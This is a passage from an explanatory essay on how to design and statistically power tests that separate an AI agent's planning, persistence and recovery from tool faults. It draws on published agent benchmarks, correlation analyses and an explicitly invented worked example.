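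In the earlier model, independent probabilities multiply, so if planning and recovery are independent, a fault should remove the same proportion of successes with or without a plan. An interaction of zero therefore would not mean that they are independent. With the plan, 78/92 of the successes remain under the fault, or about 85%. Without a plan, the success rate is 76%, so the same proportion would leave 64% under the fault, a loss of 12 points. The actual rate is 50%, so this invented agent handles the fault worse than independence predicts when it also has to plan for itself.

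### How many runs a 10-point difference needs

Testers often choose enough runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For two success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> that differ by *d*, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{d^2}.$$

Distinguishing 50% from 60% takes about 385 runs in each of the two conditions (7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01). Distinguishing 85% from 95% takes about 140 in each.

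The eight-condition design uses runs efficiently because every run helps estimate all three main effects. With success rates near 50%, detecting a 10-point main effect takes about 100 runs per condition, or 800 in total. An interaction is a difference between differences, so detecting one of the same size takes four times as many runs, about 400 per condition or 3,200 in total. For the invented results above, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for each main effect and 6 points for the interaction, so the interaction of 12 points could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 18.

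The tester needs many versions of the river task, with different rivers, lengths and distractions, because running one version 400 times would give a result that applies only to that version. In *APIFlow-Bench*, treating repeated runs of the same chains as independent would have made the confidence intervals roughly half as wide as they should be. The tester should run each version in all eight conditions, which also pairs each faulted run with a clean one so that the tester can calculate conditional recovery.

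Many benchmarks are too small for this level of precision. Chen and colleagues estimate noise of 5 to 7 points for the *BENCH2ROBUST* task sets with 50 to 114 tasks. A 10-point gap between two models on one of those sets could easily be due to chance.

### Faults that require a new plan

A recovery test also tests planning if a data source closes permanently, because the agent has to work out different steps. A busy API doesn't cause this problem, since the agent still needs the same steps.

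*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions for querying databases. Every question had at least two solutions that shared no functions. When an agent called a function that would have solved the problem, the software could disable that function and tell the agent to try another. Accuracy fell from 71.4% to 41.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 60.5% to 38.4% for GPT-4o, both of which are now old models.

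Much of the difficulty was finding the alternative. In a version without searching, the prompt listed only the functions needed for the two solutions, and Qwen2.5-72B lost little accuracy when one failed. With searching, 53% to 66% of each model's failures occurred because the right function never appeared in its search results. An agent may therefore respond sensibly to the error but still fail this test because it doesn't know what else is available.

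*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines searching with longer tasks. Its 327 retail tasks draw on 1,665 tools, and the shortest solution to each takes five to nine calls. When blocking is on, the software replaces some useful tools with ones that return errors, return wrong values or do something slightly different, but at least one working route always remains. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks without blocking, about 30% when blocking left one route that was not necessarily the longest, and 11.36% under the most severe blocking, which left only the longest route.

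This drop reflects both the fault and the longer task, because accuracy also falls with task length when no tools are blocked. A tester could separate the two effects by removing the blocked tools from the library. The agent would then have to find the same long route but would have no broken tools to notice or abandon.

The failures also looked similar with and without blocking. In failed runs, agents had already found a tool that could advance the task before 78.0% of their unproductive calls without blocking and 71.1% with it. Allowing up to five more chances after a wrong answer raised most models' scores by less than 5 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that blocking exposes an existing weakness in choosing tools and replanning. On this evidence, the score with blocking mainly measures planning under harder conditions.

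Silent faults cause a separate problem that better planning alone would not fix. Agents used the wrong value in a later call after 42.2% of the silent faults they encountered, but they never reused an explicit error message as a value.

A permanent fault also complicates the eight-condition design, because the supplied plan stops working. The tester can leave the old plan in place, which tests whether the agent abandons it, or supply a new plan after the fault. Comparing the results shows how much of the apparent difficulty with recovery comes from difficulty with planning.

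### Faults that require knowledge of the state

Suppose the connection drops while the agent is saving 365 daily readings, and only 212 reach the file. Saving everything again could create 212 duplicates, while doing nothing would leave 153 days missing. The agent has to find out what the file contains before choosing a repair. In *UndoBench*, agents recovered from interrupted writes only when they checked the state first.

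In the eight-condition design, a display stating that the file contains 212 rows would give the agent most of what it needs to recover from a half-finished write, so supplying the state would help much more with the fault than without it. In the invented results for the busy API, the fault lowers the score by 18 points when the state is supplied and by 22 when it isn't, and this 4-point interaction could be chance. The half-finished write should produce a much larger interaction. The tester should report that interaction, because dividing the failure into state and recovery parts would be arbitrary.

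The same difficulty arises in larger environments. *ComplexMCP*, a benchmark with more than 300 interdependent tools, reports that agents often assume a clean starting state without checking, and that they give up too early after recoverable errors. Either habit could leave the same incomplete file after an interrupted write.

### Evidence that the scores measure different things

Some models that perform about equally well without faults perform very differently with them. On a set of 473 shop tasks in *BENCH2ROBUST*, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's pass rate fell from 71.9% without faults to 25.2% with them, while MiniMax-M2.5's fell from 71.0% to 61.3%. All seven models scored between 67% and 74% without faults, so those scores barely predicted the difference. Differences in recovery may not explain the whole gap, because a model that makes more calls can also encounter more faults.

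Abilities also change differently with model size. In ToolMaze, the recovery rate rose more slowly with size than clean success did. In *Hell or High Water*, larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models were generally more accurate but no better at withstanding a disabled function. Rakhsha and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models gained more from a correct description of the state, while the benefit of planning help hardly changed with size.

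Even planning may not be a single ability. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen, Gemma and Granite models on 1,040 planning questions and compared statistical explanations of their answers. The explanation that best balanced fit and simplicity used two abilities, working out what an action does next and working out which states are reachable. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but had little effect on the second.

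That statistical model multiplies the probabilities for the two abilities, much like the *p* × *m* × *c* model of the river task, so strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other. It predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, a modest improvement over the 84.7% for a model with one ability. The questions were symbolic puzzles rather than tasks with working tools, so the same division may not hold for agents.

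Error profiles are weaker evidence. In *PlanBench-XL*, GPT-5.4 gave up in 77.3% of its analysed failures when no tools were blocked and 80.6% when some were. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 90.8% and 85.1% of its analysed failures, respectively. The two models failed differently, but each failed in much the same way with or without blocking, so these profiles could reflect general habits rather than separate planning and recovery abilities.

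### Evidence that they measure the same thing

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large factor. A second factor, only borderline significant, seemed to combine strength on agent tasks with weakness in vision and mathematics.

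None of these analyses compared separate scores for planning, persistence and recovery. The closest result for agents is in the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, where whole-plan and next-action rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but both rankings are based on forms of planning.

The choice of models and tasks can greatly change such a correlation. For seven models, the rank correlation between clean and faulted scores, calculated from the published results, is 0.27 on the 473 shop tasks in *BENCH2ROBUST* and 0.93 on BFCL. The models' clean scores on BFCL range from 26.0% to 81.5%, so differences in general ability mostly determine their ranking. On the shop tasks, the clean scores are so close that small random differences can reorder the models. Seven models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

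Sharing a scoring method can also make scores look related. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 single-turn benchmarks. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the scoring format was a better predictor of which benchmarks ranked models similarly than the concept they were meant to measure. Rankings were especially similar among benchmarks scored by a model judge. A planning score and a recovery score from the same judge could therefore agree partly because of the judge.

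The harness and prompt have a similar influence. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly different parts of an agent's set-up were associated with its failures. For planning and exploration, the association was 0.271 for the information given to the agent and 0.084 for the choice of model. Information also ranked first on the other five dimensions. An apparent difference between two models' planning may therefore come from differences in the information their harnesses gave them.

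Perfect scores can hide differences in ability. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives tools uninformative names, so agents have to discover what the tools do. When 15% of actions failed at random, the share of task sequences that Qwen 3.6 27B completed fell from 55% to 35%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every sequence with or without the failures. The random failures were too easy to reveal any weakness in Gemini's error recovery, but its completion rate fell to 90% when a quarter of the tool names changed partway through, which showed that outdated knowledge could still mislead it.

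Measuring planning, persistence and recovery separately may help a developer repair an agent even if it adds little to a ranking of models. Larger models may be better at all three, which would produce one strong general factor in correlations across models. But a particular agent can still fail because it lost a baseline value, and an experiment on that agent can show that restoring the value fixes the failure.

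Testers could find out whether the three measurements also add to a ranking by borrowing a design from social science that Desai and colleagues adapted for AI benchmarks. They would measure planning, persistence and recovery on many models, using at least two methods for each ability, such as grading the final state and examining the trajectory. If the abilities are distinct, two measures of planning should agree more closely than a planning score and a recovery score do, even when the planning and recovery scores come from the same method.

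The 44,362 full run records that Wan and colleagues released with *APIFlow-Bench* contain some of the necessary data. Their published capability scores pool all 19 models, so they don't show whether the same models lead in every category. Researchers could use the records to check, but the results would be imprecise with only 19 models. For example, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.54 to 0.92.
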